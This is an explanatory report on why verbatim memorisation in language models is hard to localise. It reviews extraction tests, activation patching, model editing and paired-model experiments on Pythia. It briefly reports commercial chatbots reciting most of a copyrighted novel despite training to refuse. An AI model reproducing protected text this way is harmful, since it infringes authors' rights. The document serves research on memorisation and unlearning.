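# Why verbatim memorisation in language models is hard to localise

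## Memorised text, and what it means to locate it in a model

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text from very large collections of books, web pages and computer code. Most of what they produce is new, but a model given the opening of a passage from its training data sometimes continues it word for word for a paragraph or more. Researchers call this verbatim memorisation. In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and attached a 127-page exhibit in which GPT-4 reproduced the newspaper's articles when given their opening sentences, as a Stanford AI Lab blog post recounts.

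If a model can recite a passage, the passage must have left some trace in the model. Localisation means identifying the positions, components or weights responsible for a behaviour. For memorised text, this includes determining whether the trace sits in a few places that an engineer could find and remove, or is spread through the whole network.

### Reciting one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Under greedy decoding, the software that runs the model adds the most probable token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Reciting 50 tokens therefore takes 50 predictions, and each prediction after the first is based on text that includes the tokens already produced. Most models of about 7 billion parameters (the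 adjustable numbers in the network) can continue the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* with "thank you very much". When such a model predicts "much", its input already ends in "thank you very".

A long exact match leaves very little room for error. If a slightly damaged model got each token right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would reproduce all 50 tokens correctly only about 36% of the time. At 90% accuracy per token, that falls to about 0.5%. These figures are illustrative, because real predictions are not independent.

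The usual test for memorisation builds on this standard. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues call a text extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model produces it under greedy decoding when given some *k* tokens that directly precede it in the training data. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. In what follows, the prompt is the text that the model receives, and the memorised continuation is the training text that it then reproduces. Most researchers take 100 tokens of training text, use the first 50 as the prompt and require the model to reproduce the next 50 exactly. In Carlini and colleagues' data, 50 tokens came to about 25 words. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) uses 32 tokens for the prompt and 32 for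 the continuation. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a softer measure, the share of tokens in the continuation that match the training text.

The test is convenient, but its results depend on the set-up. With a 6-billion-parameter model and a test set weighted towards duplicated text, Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of sequences from prompts of 50 tokens and 65% from prompts of 450. Adding text before the prompt can also change the result. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that some passages remain extractable whatever comes before, while others, mostly borderline cases, do not. Exact matching also misses near-copies. For one book passage, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured a probability of zero for the exact text but 0.86 for a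 version within five edits of it. The test also counts some outputs as memorised when they match the training data only because any competent model would have predicted them.

### Why anyone wants to remove it

Developers train deployed chatbots to refuse to recite protected text, but this only partly works. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial systems the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and asked them to continue it (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with this plain request and reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the book, respectively, nearly verbatim. That book is an extreme case, but most of the experiments, which covered eleven books in copyright, recovered 10% or less.

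Whether a trained model itself contains copies of its training data is now a legal question. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending suits over generative AI and copyright. A German court has held that ChatGPT itself contained a copy of song lyrics, an English court reached the opposite result for an image generator, and American courts have yet to address the question. A developer who must remove a text from a trained model can train a new one without it, at great expense, or attempt unlearning, which means changing the existing model so that it no longer produces the chosen data. Unlearning can cause collateral damage, which is harm to outputs the edit was not meant to change. An edit confined to the parts of the model responsible for the text should cause less of this damage.

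### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers, a type of neural network whose anatomy Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out in a form that later work on localisation has relied on. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each token keeps its own place in the sequence, its token position, and the vector at that position then passes through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so that the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this as

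h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the residual stream at position i after layer l, a is the contribution of that layer's attention heads and m that of its MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). After the last layer, the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the vector at the final position.

Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Each head takes something from the residual stream at one or more positions and adds it to the stream at another. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and they are the only parts of the network that connect positions. The MLP handles each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has entries. Each neuron computes one number from the vector at its position and adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to that number.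 Heads, MLP layers and neurons all count as components in this report.

A 50-token prompt in a 12-layer model thus produces a grid of 600 residual-stream vectors. Each new prompt produces a new grid, but the weights (the parameters inside the heads and MLPs) stay fixed after training.

"Where is the passage?" can then be a question about which positions in the grid the memorised continuation depends on, such as the vector at a rare name early in the prompt or the vectors at many words. It can also be about which components, such as heads or neurons, the recitation needs, or about which weights training changed to store the text. These questions can have different answers. Suppose one head carries rare names forward to the end of the prompt in every text that contains one. Recitation may well fail without that head, even though its weights need not store any of the passage. The distinction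 matters for unlearning because the grid vanishes after each run, so a lasting removal has to change the weights or permanently switch off a component, which is equivalent.

### Breaking a recitation and restoring one

Researchers test whether part of a model matters by changing it and looking at the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the main technique, patching, with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting one internal value with the corresponding saved one, and checks whether the output shifts from Rome towards Paris. The saved value can also come from another model. Ablation, a blunter method, switches a component off, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over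 many texts.

Either technique can be used in a disruption test, which takes a run in which the model recites the passage and damages one part of the model. If the recitation stops, that part was necessary. A recovery test takes a run in which the model does not recite the passage, because the prompt or the model is different, and patches in a value from a run in which it does. If the memorised text appears, that value was sufficient to restore the recitation. When both runs use the same model, Heimersheim and Nanda call the disruption test noising and the recovery test denoising. They warn that neither result implies the other.

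An invented example shows how a component can pass the disruption test but fail the recovery test. A model has memorised the line "The heron counts seven lamps", one token per word, and the prompt is "The heron counts". Component A responds to "heron", component B responds to "counts", and component C makes "seven" the most probable next token, but only when A and B are both active. Ablating A makes "seven" disappear, so A passes the disruption test. When A's value from the heron run is patched into a run on "The butcher sleeps", B is still inactive, so C has no effect, "seven" does not appear, and A fails the recovery test.

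If the wiring instead lets either A or B activate C, and both respond to "heron", then patching A into the butcher run produces "seven". Ablating A in the heron run doesn't change the output, because B still activates C. Real models contain backups of this kind. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which experimenters disabled one component and others compensated for about 70% of its effect.

The results of the two tests differ more for longer passages. Suppose another component, D, produces "lamps", but only when "seven" is already in the text. Damaging C spoils the line from its first token, so a disruption test scored on exact recitation will count C as necessary for the whole line, even though C supplies only one word. If an experimenter patches C's output into a model that wasn't trained on the line, that model may produce "seven" and then continue differently, because its version of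 D hasn't learned to produce "lamps". Spoiling one prediction is enough to break a 50-token recitation, but recovering it requires all 50 predictions to be right. Stopping a passage by damaging a component is therefore weak evidence that the passage is stored there.

Recovery tests can also mislead, because a vector from a late layer carries the results of everything computed before it. If the experimenter patches the final layer's vector at the last position, the model will always recover the next token, since it computes its probabilities from that vector alone. This recovery doesn't show where the text is stored. Using a different score, or a different way of corrupting the prompt, can also lead to different conclusions about which parts are important, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports.

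### From short facts to long passages

The expectation that memorised text can be located in a model comes largely from research on facts. Meng and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In their method, causal tracing, they first ran the model normally and saved its internal vectors. They then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually made the model get the answer wrong. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored a single saved vector. They scored that vector by how much restoring it raised the probability of "Seattle".

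Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token produced a gain that peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add its properties to the residual stream, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt.

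They checked the idea by rewriting facts. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one weight matrix W in a middle-layer MLP as a lookup table that turns key vectors into value vectors. The key k is the pattern of neuron activity at the subject's last token. The value v is a vector that they optimise until the model gives a new answer, such as "Paris". The edited matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

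where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and Λ is a vector chosen so that Ŵk equals v exactly. Among all the matrices that meet this condition, Ŵ disturbs the values for other keys least. In tests on 7,500 false facts, the new answer overtook the old one practically every time, and for 96.4% of reworded prompts. On questions about similar subjects, the correct answer stayed ahead in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit, so the collateral damage was slight by that measure.

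These results made localisation look practical, and researchers still use the approach. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the tracing on Gemma-2-2B, a newer open model, to choose which layers to edit. But the scores measure the probability of one short answer, often a single token. Even for these answers, restoring the best single vector recovered a little under half of the probability lost to the noise.

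*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) tests whether a model has weights or mechanisms dedicated to recalling the long passages it has memorised. Earlier studies had proposed that a few neurons, or in one case a single attention head, played this role. If those studies were right, an engineer could remove these parts and leave the rest of the model intact. The rival view is that the model rebuilds a passage token by token with the same features it uses for all other text, so there would be no separate part to remove.

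There were reasons to doubt the analogy with facts from the start. A fact has a subject, and the subject's last token is a natural place for the model to gather its properties. A paragraph of prose has no such place, and the model computes each of its tokens at a different position. *ManiEdit* (2026) notes a related limit in model editing, where one key and one value are effective for a short fact but often not enough for a long text. That is evidence about what an editor can write into a model, but training may store a passage differently.

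If a model has parts dedicated to one memorised passage, both causal tests should detect them. Ablating those parts should stop the model from reciting the passage and affect little else, and patching their output into a model that never trained on the passage should make that model recite it. When Huang and colleagues tried the patching, they could get the second model to produce the next one or two tokens of the passage, but almost never four.

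## Moving internal states from a model that memorised a text to one that did not

This patching needs a second model that never trained on the passage but otherwise resembles the first as closely as possible. Such a model also helps distinguish memorised text from text that is predictable without training on it. For example, when given a list of abbreviations for liver enzymes, Pythia 6.9B continues it word for word with text that occurs only once in its training data, which looks like memorisation after a single exposure. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers published the training data and many checkpoints (versions saved during training), so researchers can examine a model as it was before it trained on a given text. Stanford AI Lab reports that a checkpoint saved before the model trained on this text already produced the same continuation, so the text was predictable from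 the prompt and reproducing it did not require memorisation.

### Two models that differ in a handful of passages

Huang and colleagues therefore made their own pairs of models. For the patching experiment, they took the 12-layer Pythia 160M after 80,000 training steps and continued training two copies. The control model trained on the next part of the original data. The treatment model trained on the same data in the same order, except that an injected passage replaced one training example at regular intervals. Each passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples.

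Huang and colleagues needed passages that were new to both copies, so they collected 100 texts of 256 tokens each from Wikipedia, BBC News, scientific papers, novels and computer code. All were published after the end of 2020, the cutoff for Pythia's training data, and they checked that none shared more than 50 characters in a row with that data. They also made a version of each text with its tokens in random order, to see how far memorisation depends on the structure of ordinary language. Each training run contained four to ten passages, which made up less than 0.04% of its data.

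The optimiser, the algorithm that turns prediction errors into changes of the weights, relies on running averages of earlier changes. If training resumes halfway without these averages, the first few batches have an outsized effect, so Huang and colleagues first trained on a million examples to build the averages up. They could not fully match the original training, using examples of 256 tokens instead of 2,048 and batches of 128 examples instead of 1,024. Both copies were trained this way, so these changes cannot explain a difference between the two, though the original Pythia models may memorise somewhat differently.

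Comparing such pairs before any patching showed that copies made from later checkpoints memorised longer stretches than copies made from earlier ones, and that they usually memorised more of the ordinary passages than of the shuffled ones. In a related test without a control copy, Pythia 6.9B was trained once on a passage, in a batch of 128, and could then reproduce at most about 12 tokens of an ordinary text and 5 of a shuffled one. Memorisation seems to build on what the model has already learned about language. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study models throughout their training, counts this set-up among the rigorous methods for studying memorisation.

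### What the patch moves

Huang and colleagues give both models the same prompt. They patch the treatment model's internal values into the control model at every prompt position and let the control model continue the text. Since the prompt is the same, the patched values differ from the ones they replace only because the treatment model was trained on the injected passages. They present this method as new, but *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which uses a similar pair of models to study contradictory facts, credits patching between models to Prakash and colleagues (2024).

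Huang and colleagues patched one layer at a time. To test the MLP in layer i, they compared three patches, each of which leaves a different sum in the control model's residual stream after that layer. In the table, T marks values from the treatment model and C marks values from the control model. As before, h, a and m are the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output.

| Patch | Control model's residual stream after layer i |
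|---|---|
| Baseline | h_T(i−1) + a_T(i) + output of the control MLP for the control model's own input |
| MLP input | h_T(i−1) + a_T(i) + output of the control MLP for the treatment model's input |
| MLP output | h_T(i−1) + a_T(i) + m_T(i) |

The MLP-output patch copies in the treatment model's complete residual stream, h_T(i), at every prompt position, so it carries over everything that model has computed up to that layer. Only the comparison between patches isolates the MLP, although Huang and colleagues describe their result as one about "individual model components". For attention, they repeat the procedure with the roles of attention and MLP swapped.

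They score each patch by a success rate, p(n): the percentage of examples in which the first n tokens from the patched control model match the memorised continuation. They tried n = 1, 2 and 4. From the single-layer success rates they then compute a ratio, which this report will call the reuse ratio:

R = (p_input − p_baseline) / (p_output − p_baseline)

The denominator is the gain from adding the treatment model's MLP output. The numerator is the part of that gain that the control model's MLP can produce when given the treatment model's input.

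Suppose there are 1,000 test tokens, and the baseline patch yields the memorised token 200 times (20%), the MLP-input patch 410 times (41%) and the MLP-output patch 500 times (50%). R is then 21/30, or 0.7, so the control model's MLP supplies 70% of the gain even though it never trained on the passages. If the MLP-input patch had succeeded only 290 times, R would be 9/30, or 0.3, and most of the gain would depend on what the treatment model's MLP had learned from the passages. R means little when the MLP-output patch barely improves on the baseline. Success rates of 20%, 21% and 22% give an R of 0.5, but each rate differs from the next by only ten tokens.

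### One token, sometimes two

The test data were 2,000 tokens from 120 memorised sequences, some of them shuffled. The control model predicted about a quarter of these tokens without any patch, and Huang and colleagues left them out of the analysis. The control model's success on these tokens means that a fair part of an exact recitation is ordinary prediction.

Patching the residual stream after the last layer made the control model produce the memorised token 85% of the time. Huang and colleagues do not state n for this figure, but it must be 1, because the rates for longer stretches are so low. Such a patch never fails within a single model. Here, however, the control model uses its own weights to turn the final vector into probabilities, and the small differences between those weights and the treatment model's changed the answer in 15% of cases. The 85% figure therefore shows only that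 the control model can usually use the treatment model's states.

Some patches still succeeded for two tokens, but the success rate fell to almost zero for four. Huang and colleagues consider this consistent with another of their findings, that information about a memorised passage is distributed across tokens. Stanford AI Lab's account adds that these include the tokens the model has just generated. Later papers have repeated the conclusion, including *Guess or Recall?* (2025), which cites it as a reason why a memorised paragraph can't be reduced to one encoding at one point in the model.

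The reuse ratio was above 50% for most attention and MLP layers. It was about 30% for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4, counting from 0. These values are for a single token, because the ratio's denominator is almost zero for four tokens.

Huang and colleagues read the high ratios as a sign that recitation relies largely on general language ability. That is reasonable, but the two models began as identical copies and then trained on nearly the same data, so their weights must be very similar. One would expect an R close to 100% in any layer that had learned nothing about the passages. Partial localisation would therefore produce roughly the observed pattern, with a high R in most layers and a low R in a few early ones. Huang and colleagues themselves write that the low-R layers likely store memorised information. They add that even in those layers the control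 model's weights reproduce about 30% of the effect, which would make it hard to isolate what the layers have stored.

A different method points to the same part of the network. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They broke down the change in a model's prediction error on a passage into contributions from each training example and each group of weights. The contributions to memorisation were spread over the whole model, with clear peaks in the lower layers and in the MLPs. The method is approximate because it estimates the training updates from saved checkpoints, but it shares none of the assumptions behind R.

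The baseline patch is the weak point of R. It combines the treatment model's residual stream with an MLP output that the control model computed for a different input, and no model produces that mixture in normal use. Such mixtures can distort results. In one test in *Represented but misread* (2026), patching states from a fine-tuned model into its base model changed the base model's score by more than the difference between the two models. If the baseline patch distorts p_baseline in the same way, it distorts every value of R, probably by different amounts in different layers.

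### Memorising with frozen attention

Huang and colleagues also asked which weights have to change for a model to memorise a passage. They trained versions of Pythia 160M in which only the MLP weights, only the attention weights, or all weights could change. When a passage appeared once in 50,000 examples, neither restricted version memorised it. When it appeared once in 10,000, the version in which only the MLP weights could change memorised 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as the unrestricted version. It did this with attention heads that had learned nothing from the passages and still moved information between positions as they had before.

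The attention-only version failed, and Huang and colleagues conclude from this that MLP layers are strictly necessary. I would put it less strongly, because attention accounts for only 17% of the model's weights, against 35% for the MLPs, so the attention-only version had about half as much capacity to store anything.

A model may also behave differently under such a restriction than when all its weights can change. Still, the result narrows the search, because it means that changes to the MLPs alone can store most of a passage.

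Eichin and colleagues stopped models from reciting by setting their most influential internal parameters to zero. Most of these parameters lay in attention layers, and in models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough. This may seem to conflict with the result of moving internal states between models, but it is a disruption test, and the head may only carry information forward.

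### Other reasons for the fall

The fall from one token to four has at least two possible causes that have nothing to do with how widely the model spreads a passage. One is the arithmetic that makes long exact matches fragile. If tokens succeed independently, it already matters over four of them:

| Success per token | Two tokens in a row | Four tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
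| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.008 |

A layer whose patch works half the time for one token would work about 6% of the time for four, which is hard to tell from zero on a graph. Eichin and colleagues found the same fragility by accident when they re-tested sequences that an earlier catalogue listed as memorised. Over 32 tokens, 10–20% of the sequences failed the exact-match test, although only a small fraction of the tokens differed. They attribute this to small numerical differences across computers and software.

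However, compounding alone cannot explain the low rate for four tokens. At the last layer, the rate for one token was 85%, which would compound to about 52% for four, but the reported rate is close to zero.

A patch applied after the last layer directly affects only the first new token. Suppose the prompt has 50 tokens and the experimenter patches the residual stream at all 50 positions after the last layer. The control model computes the first new token from the patched vector at position 50, then adds that token to the text at position 51. The attention heads at position 51 use only the vectors that earlier positions held before each layer. Since no layer comes after the last one, nothing at position 51 uses the patched vectors. The control model therefore treats the text as if someone had typed the prompt followed by the first new token, and it gets the second token right only if it would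 have predicted it from that text anyway.

It does so for about a quarter of memorised tokens. If that rate holds throughout, a last-layer patch should produce four correct tokens in about 0.85 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 of cases, or 1.3%. This estimate does not depend on how the treatment model stores the passage.

A patch in a middle layer affects more of the computation, because the later layers at the prompt positions work from the patched vectors and attention heads at position 51 can read the results. But every weight that acts at position 51 still belongs to the control model, including the weights in the early layers, where R was lowest. If the treatment model had learned to produce the next token of the passage in response to the most recent one, as component D did in the heron example, the control model would lack that response at every new position.

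All this assumes that Huang and colleagues patched the prompt once and did not patch the positions generated after it. Their paper defines the patch at "all trigger tokens", meaning the prompt, and mentions no patch at later positions. Their released code does not settle the question, because the repository's front page lists scripts for the injection training, for testing which tokens depend on the prompt, and for evaluating unlearning methods, but none for patching between models.

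At most 120 of the 2,000 test tokens can be the first of a continuation, and a last-layer patch affects only the token directly after the patched positions. An 85% success rate over the whole sample therefore implies that the patch covered all the text before each tested token, including earlier parts of the memorised passage. If the experimenters had renewed the patch in this way after every generated token, four-token success at the last layer should have been near 52%. A rate near zero fits the 1.3% expected if the new positions were left unpatched.

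The result of a similar experiment depended on the choice of positions. *Represented but misread* moved states between two versions of OLMo 2, an open model, before and after fine-tuning. On textbook summaries, the base model scored −0.12 and the fine-tuned model scored −0.50. Patching the fine-tuned model's states into the base model at the positions of the text itself left the score between −0.17 and −0.05, whichever layer was patched. Patching the positions after the text brought it to −0.50 at layer 12. Someone who patched only the text positions would have concluded that no single layer carried the difference.

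The experiment by Huang and colleagues is evidence against the idea that the prompt's internal states at some layer contain the next several tokens in a form that the control model can decode. If they did, a patch at that layer should have produced more than one or two tokens. This evidence is limited because the control model was never trained to decode such a state. Huang and colleagues separately found, within a single model, that some memorised tokens depend on the words just before them and not on the prompt, which is better evidence that generated tokens matter.

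Success would fall from one token to four whether the passage was stored in a few weights or spread through the whole network. If a treatment model stored an entire passage in one MLP layer, with separate neurons for each next token, an engineer could remove the passage by editing that layer. Yet four-token success in the patching experiment would still be close to zero, because the control model's own MLP, which lacks those neurons, would process every new position.

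### Moving weights instead of states

Patching could be extended to each new position as the control model generates it, using states from the treatment model's run on the same text. At the last layer, however, the treatment model would then be doing nearly all the computation, and the control model would reproduce most of the passage without showing where the text is stored. A useful version would patch only one component's output at every position, old and new. Even then, a component may matter because it passes on what earlier ones computed, rather than because it stores the text.

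Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that patching a state overwrites all the information that had already reached it, so an experimenter cannot tell whether a component retrieves information or only relays it. To avoid this, they replace selected weights of a pretrained model with those of a fine-tuned version, at chosen token positions, while the model runs, and leave the rest of the computation intact. They fine-tuned four models, including Pythia 2.8B, on invented facts about which actors starred together. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last position before the answer recovered nearly all of the new knowledge, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none.

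In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to single attention heads and neurons in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. They distinguish early components whose weights appear to hold the new ability from middle-layer heads that gather and route its effects. Patching states alone could make those heads look like the source of the ability. Neither method has yet been tested on long exact matches, since Nief and colleagues accept an answer if its first token is among the model's five most probable, and Sun and colleagues score an internal vector.

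For memorised passages, the corresponding test would put the treatment model's weights for one layer into the control model and leave them there for every position, including those generated later. The MLPs in layers 1 and 3 are the natural first candidates. If they make the control model recite 30 or 40 tokens, the passage is largely localised in them, regardless of the state-patching results. If success grows only slowly as more layers are added, there would be much stronger evidence than there is now that the passage is distributed. Putting the control model's weights into the treatment model would serve as the disruption test. *Reason to Rote* (2025) does something similar with activations instead of weights, moving MLP activations from a model saved before memorisation into the same model after memorisation.

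The scoring should also test each token separately, with the model given the correct text up to that point, so that earlier errors don't compound. Comparing this score with one from free recitation would then measure how much errors accumulate. The opening tokens need their own score. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* found that the parts of a network that start a recitation can also continue it, but some parts that continue it cannot start it. Moving internal states from only those parts would fail completely in free recitation, yet still do well on later tokens when the model is given the correct preceding text.

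Larger pairs of models for such a test already exist. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained standard models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and counterparts whose training data also included book passages, biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each inserted text to appear between 0 and 256 times, and they suggest using these texts to test whether particular parameters hold the knowledge. But the two models in a Hubble pair trained separately on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, whereas the two copies of Pythia 160M trained separately only for a short final stretch. An experimenter would have to repeat the last-layer check on a Hubble pair, and see whether the success rate comes near 85%, before moving internal states between the models.

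## Which memorised tokens depend on the prompt

Huang and colleagues ran another patching experiment, inside a single model that had memorised the passages, to study which words of the prompt a recitation relies on. Moving states between two models does not reveal this. They let the model recite, replaced one internal vector at a prompt position with a vector from unrelated text, and checked whether the model still produced the next memorised token. They argue that if the prompt's internal states held the whole passage, every token of the continuation should depend on them.

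### Swapping one prompt state

Suppose the model has produced the first t − 1 tokens of the memorised continuation and is about to predict token t. Its input is the prompt followed by those t − 1 tokens. Huang and colleagues choose one prompt position and one layer, and replace the residual stream there with the one from the same position and layer when the model runs on a random sequence from its training data. The input tokens stay the same. If the model now predicts a different token, token t depends on the state they replaced. They repeat this for every prompt position and every layer.

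The test detects only direct dependence on the prompt, because the earlier tokens stay correct. In a broader sense, the prompt determines the whole recitation, since greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same prompt. Here, a token counts as independent if the model can still produce it without that prompt state, given the preceding words.

According to the code repository of Huang and colleagues, Pythia 6.9B can produce the whole first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* from "Mr and Mrs Dursley, of". Not every word it generates depends directly on that prompt. Thirteen words after the prompt ends, the model predicts "thank", and this prediction depends on the state at "Dursley" in layer 9. Stanford AI Lab suggests that this state represents features of the name, such as its connection with the novel's characters. The word "much", three words later, depends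 only on "very" and "thank", which the model has just generated.

One would expect this from the wording. "Thank" is not a likely next word after "they were perfectly normal,", so the model needs some sign of which book it is reciting to predict it. After "thank you very", almost any language model would predict "much".

### Scoring the dependence

To summarise such results, Huang and colleagues define a dependency score between 0 and 1. Let p(l) be the share of patches at location l, meaning one layer at one prompt position, after which the model still outputs the memorised token. The preprint gives the score for token t as

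d(t) = 1 − max p(l)

with the maximum taken over all locations. It also states that the first token always scores 1, because the model computes that token from the last layer's vector at the last prompt position. The two statements conflict, as three locations are enough to show. The middle figure is invented, and the other two follow from how a transformer works.

| Patched location | First memorised token survives |
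|---|---|
| Last layer, last prompt position | almost never (about 0%) |
| Middle layer, at a rare name | 30% |
| Last layer, first prompt position | always (100%) |

The last row is always 100%, because no later layer reads that vector. The maximum is therefore 100%, and the printed formula gives a score of 0, for this token and for every other token in any passage with a prompt of two or more tokens. Using the minimum gives 1 − 0 = 1, as the text requires. The intended score must be

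d(t) = 1 − min p(l)

which is the share of patches that change the token at the most damaging location.

A related measure, the number of locations a token depends on, has a similar fault. Huang and colleagues count the locations where p(l) exceeds 0.1, to leave out weak effects. As they define p(l), this would leave out the strongest effects and include every location with no effect. The count makes sense only if p(l) is instead the share of patches that change the token. Both faults look like slips in the notation, and the reported results fit the corrected versions.

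### What depended on the prompt

The main test used 50 passages, some of them shuffled, that copies of Pythia 160M had memorised. (The stated frequency of one appearance per 10 million examples is presumably a mistake for 10,000, since the training runs used only about 2 million examples.) Later tokens in the continuation were less likely to depend on the prompt. Part of this decline comes from how the score works, because a last-layer patch on the prompt can affect only the first token, so only that token is certain to score 1.

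The tokens that did not depend on the prompt often followed the grammar of the passage. For example, the object of a verb depended on the verb before it, and a closing bracket depended on the opening one. In passages without a clear structure, tokens depended on more of the prompt, especially on its rarer words.

Most dependencies on the prompt involved the middle layers. At layer 4 of this 12-layer model, a token that depended on the prompt still had one such dependency on average. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes abstract states rather than individual words. The patching result alone is weak evidence for this, because layers only add to the residual stream. The vector at "Dursley" after layer 4 can still contain the word's identity, and later layers may be using only that.

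The test gave similar results on Pythia 6.9B with 50 sequences that the model had memorised during its original training. Some tokens again did not depend on the prompt, and the dependencies of the others extended to the middle layers. The pattern therefore does not result from injecting the passages or from using a small model.

Altered prompts are better evidence that recitation doesn't depend entirely on the prompt's exact words. Pythia 6.9B still continued with "perfectly normal, thank you very much" when the prompt named "The Dursley family", moved the Dursleys to Oak Street, or replaced them with "Mr and Mrs Slytherin, of number twenty-one, Privet Drive". In general, replacing words with related ones preserved the recitation more often than replacing them with random ones. Huang and colleagues later used such altered prompts to test unlearning.

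However, a simple concept such as "characters from Harry Potter" doesn't explain the examples. The model recited the line after "Mr and Mrs Weasley, residing at four Privet Drive", but after "Mr and Mrs Weasley, of number four, Privet Drive" it wrote that the couple were "expecting their first child". The second prompt is closer to the training text, differing only in the surname. Changing "proud" to "glad" also stopped the model from reciting the line, even when the prompt kept the Dursleys' name and address.

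### Recalling some tokens and predicting the rest

Huang and colleagues propose that the model stores information about only some of the tokens in a passage and predicts the rest as it would in any other text. For example, it would need information stored from the novel to predict "thank", but could then predict "you very much" from its general knowledge of English. They add that other researchers have found both kinds of dependence, on grammar and on rare words, in transformers that had not memorised the text.

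The patching experiment can't establish this alone, because a token may be independent of the prompt without being predictable. A model could have learned from the passage that one unusual word follows another, and then produce the second word without using the prompt. The control model helps to separate these cases. It also predicted a quarter of the memorised tokens, so ordinary prediction can account for those. For the other three quarters, the treatment model must have learned something from the passage, whether or not it still used the prompt. The predictable share is probably higher for ordinary prose, because the sample included shuffled passages, in which very little is predictable.

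If prediction fills many of the gaps, better language models should memorise longer stretches, since they have fewer gaps left to store. The training experiments fit this. Huang and colleagues compared checkpoints saved at 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps, using the same learning rate (the size of each weight change) for all checkpoints of a given model, and found that later checkpoints memorised more. Pythia 2.8B also memorised more than Pythia 160M, although it was trained on each passage 20 times and the smaller model 40 times.

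Shuffled passages were harder to memorise in every case but one (the 2.8B model continued from step 10,000). This also fits the proposal, because random word order leaves almost nothing to predict. But later checkpoints also memorised longer stretches of the shuffled passages, which filling in gaps cannot explain. Huang and colleagues suggest that models also learn general ways to store arbitrary text, perhaps from web addresses, identifiers and the digits of pi in their training data.

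Álvarez Lucendo (2026), in *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, reports training conditions in which models memorised random token sequences faster than natural language. He attributes this to how easily the model can identify the sequence from its context. A few random tokens may be enough to identify a sequence, whereas many sentences begin alike. The advantage of ordinary text in Huang and colleagues' experiment may therefore depend on starting from a model that already predicts the language well.

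### Text that a model seems to remember after one exposure

If models can fill in much of a text, some apparent memories should not be memories at all. Huang and colleagues looked for them among sequences that Pythia 6.9B could recite. Of these, 94% occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. They sorted the remaining 6% by hand, and all fell into four types:

| Type | Share of the rare sequences | Example |
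|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Computer code that reuses a name given in the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | A Bible verse that also occurs with other spacing or punctuation |
| Induction | 17% | Rows of consecutive numbers |
| Composition | 8% | Abbreviations spelled out by a rule visible in the prompt |

The variations are still memorised text. The model had seen more copies than an exact search could find. As with the liver-enzyme list, an earlier checkpoint could already produce many of the others, or something very close to them. Kiyomaru, Sugiura and colleagues likewise found in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) that rare texts flagged as memorised usually had some other explanation.

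*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* had sorted memorised text along similar lines. Recitation covers sequences with at least six duplicates in the training data, such as software licences. Reconstruction covers those that follow a repeating or counting pattern, and recollection covers the rest. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of memorised sequences in Pythia 70M to 11.34% in Pythia 12B. This growth may not mean that large models increasingly remember rare text, because the rules detect only repeating and counting patterns. The paper notes that recollected code consists largely of templates that the rules miss.

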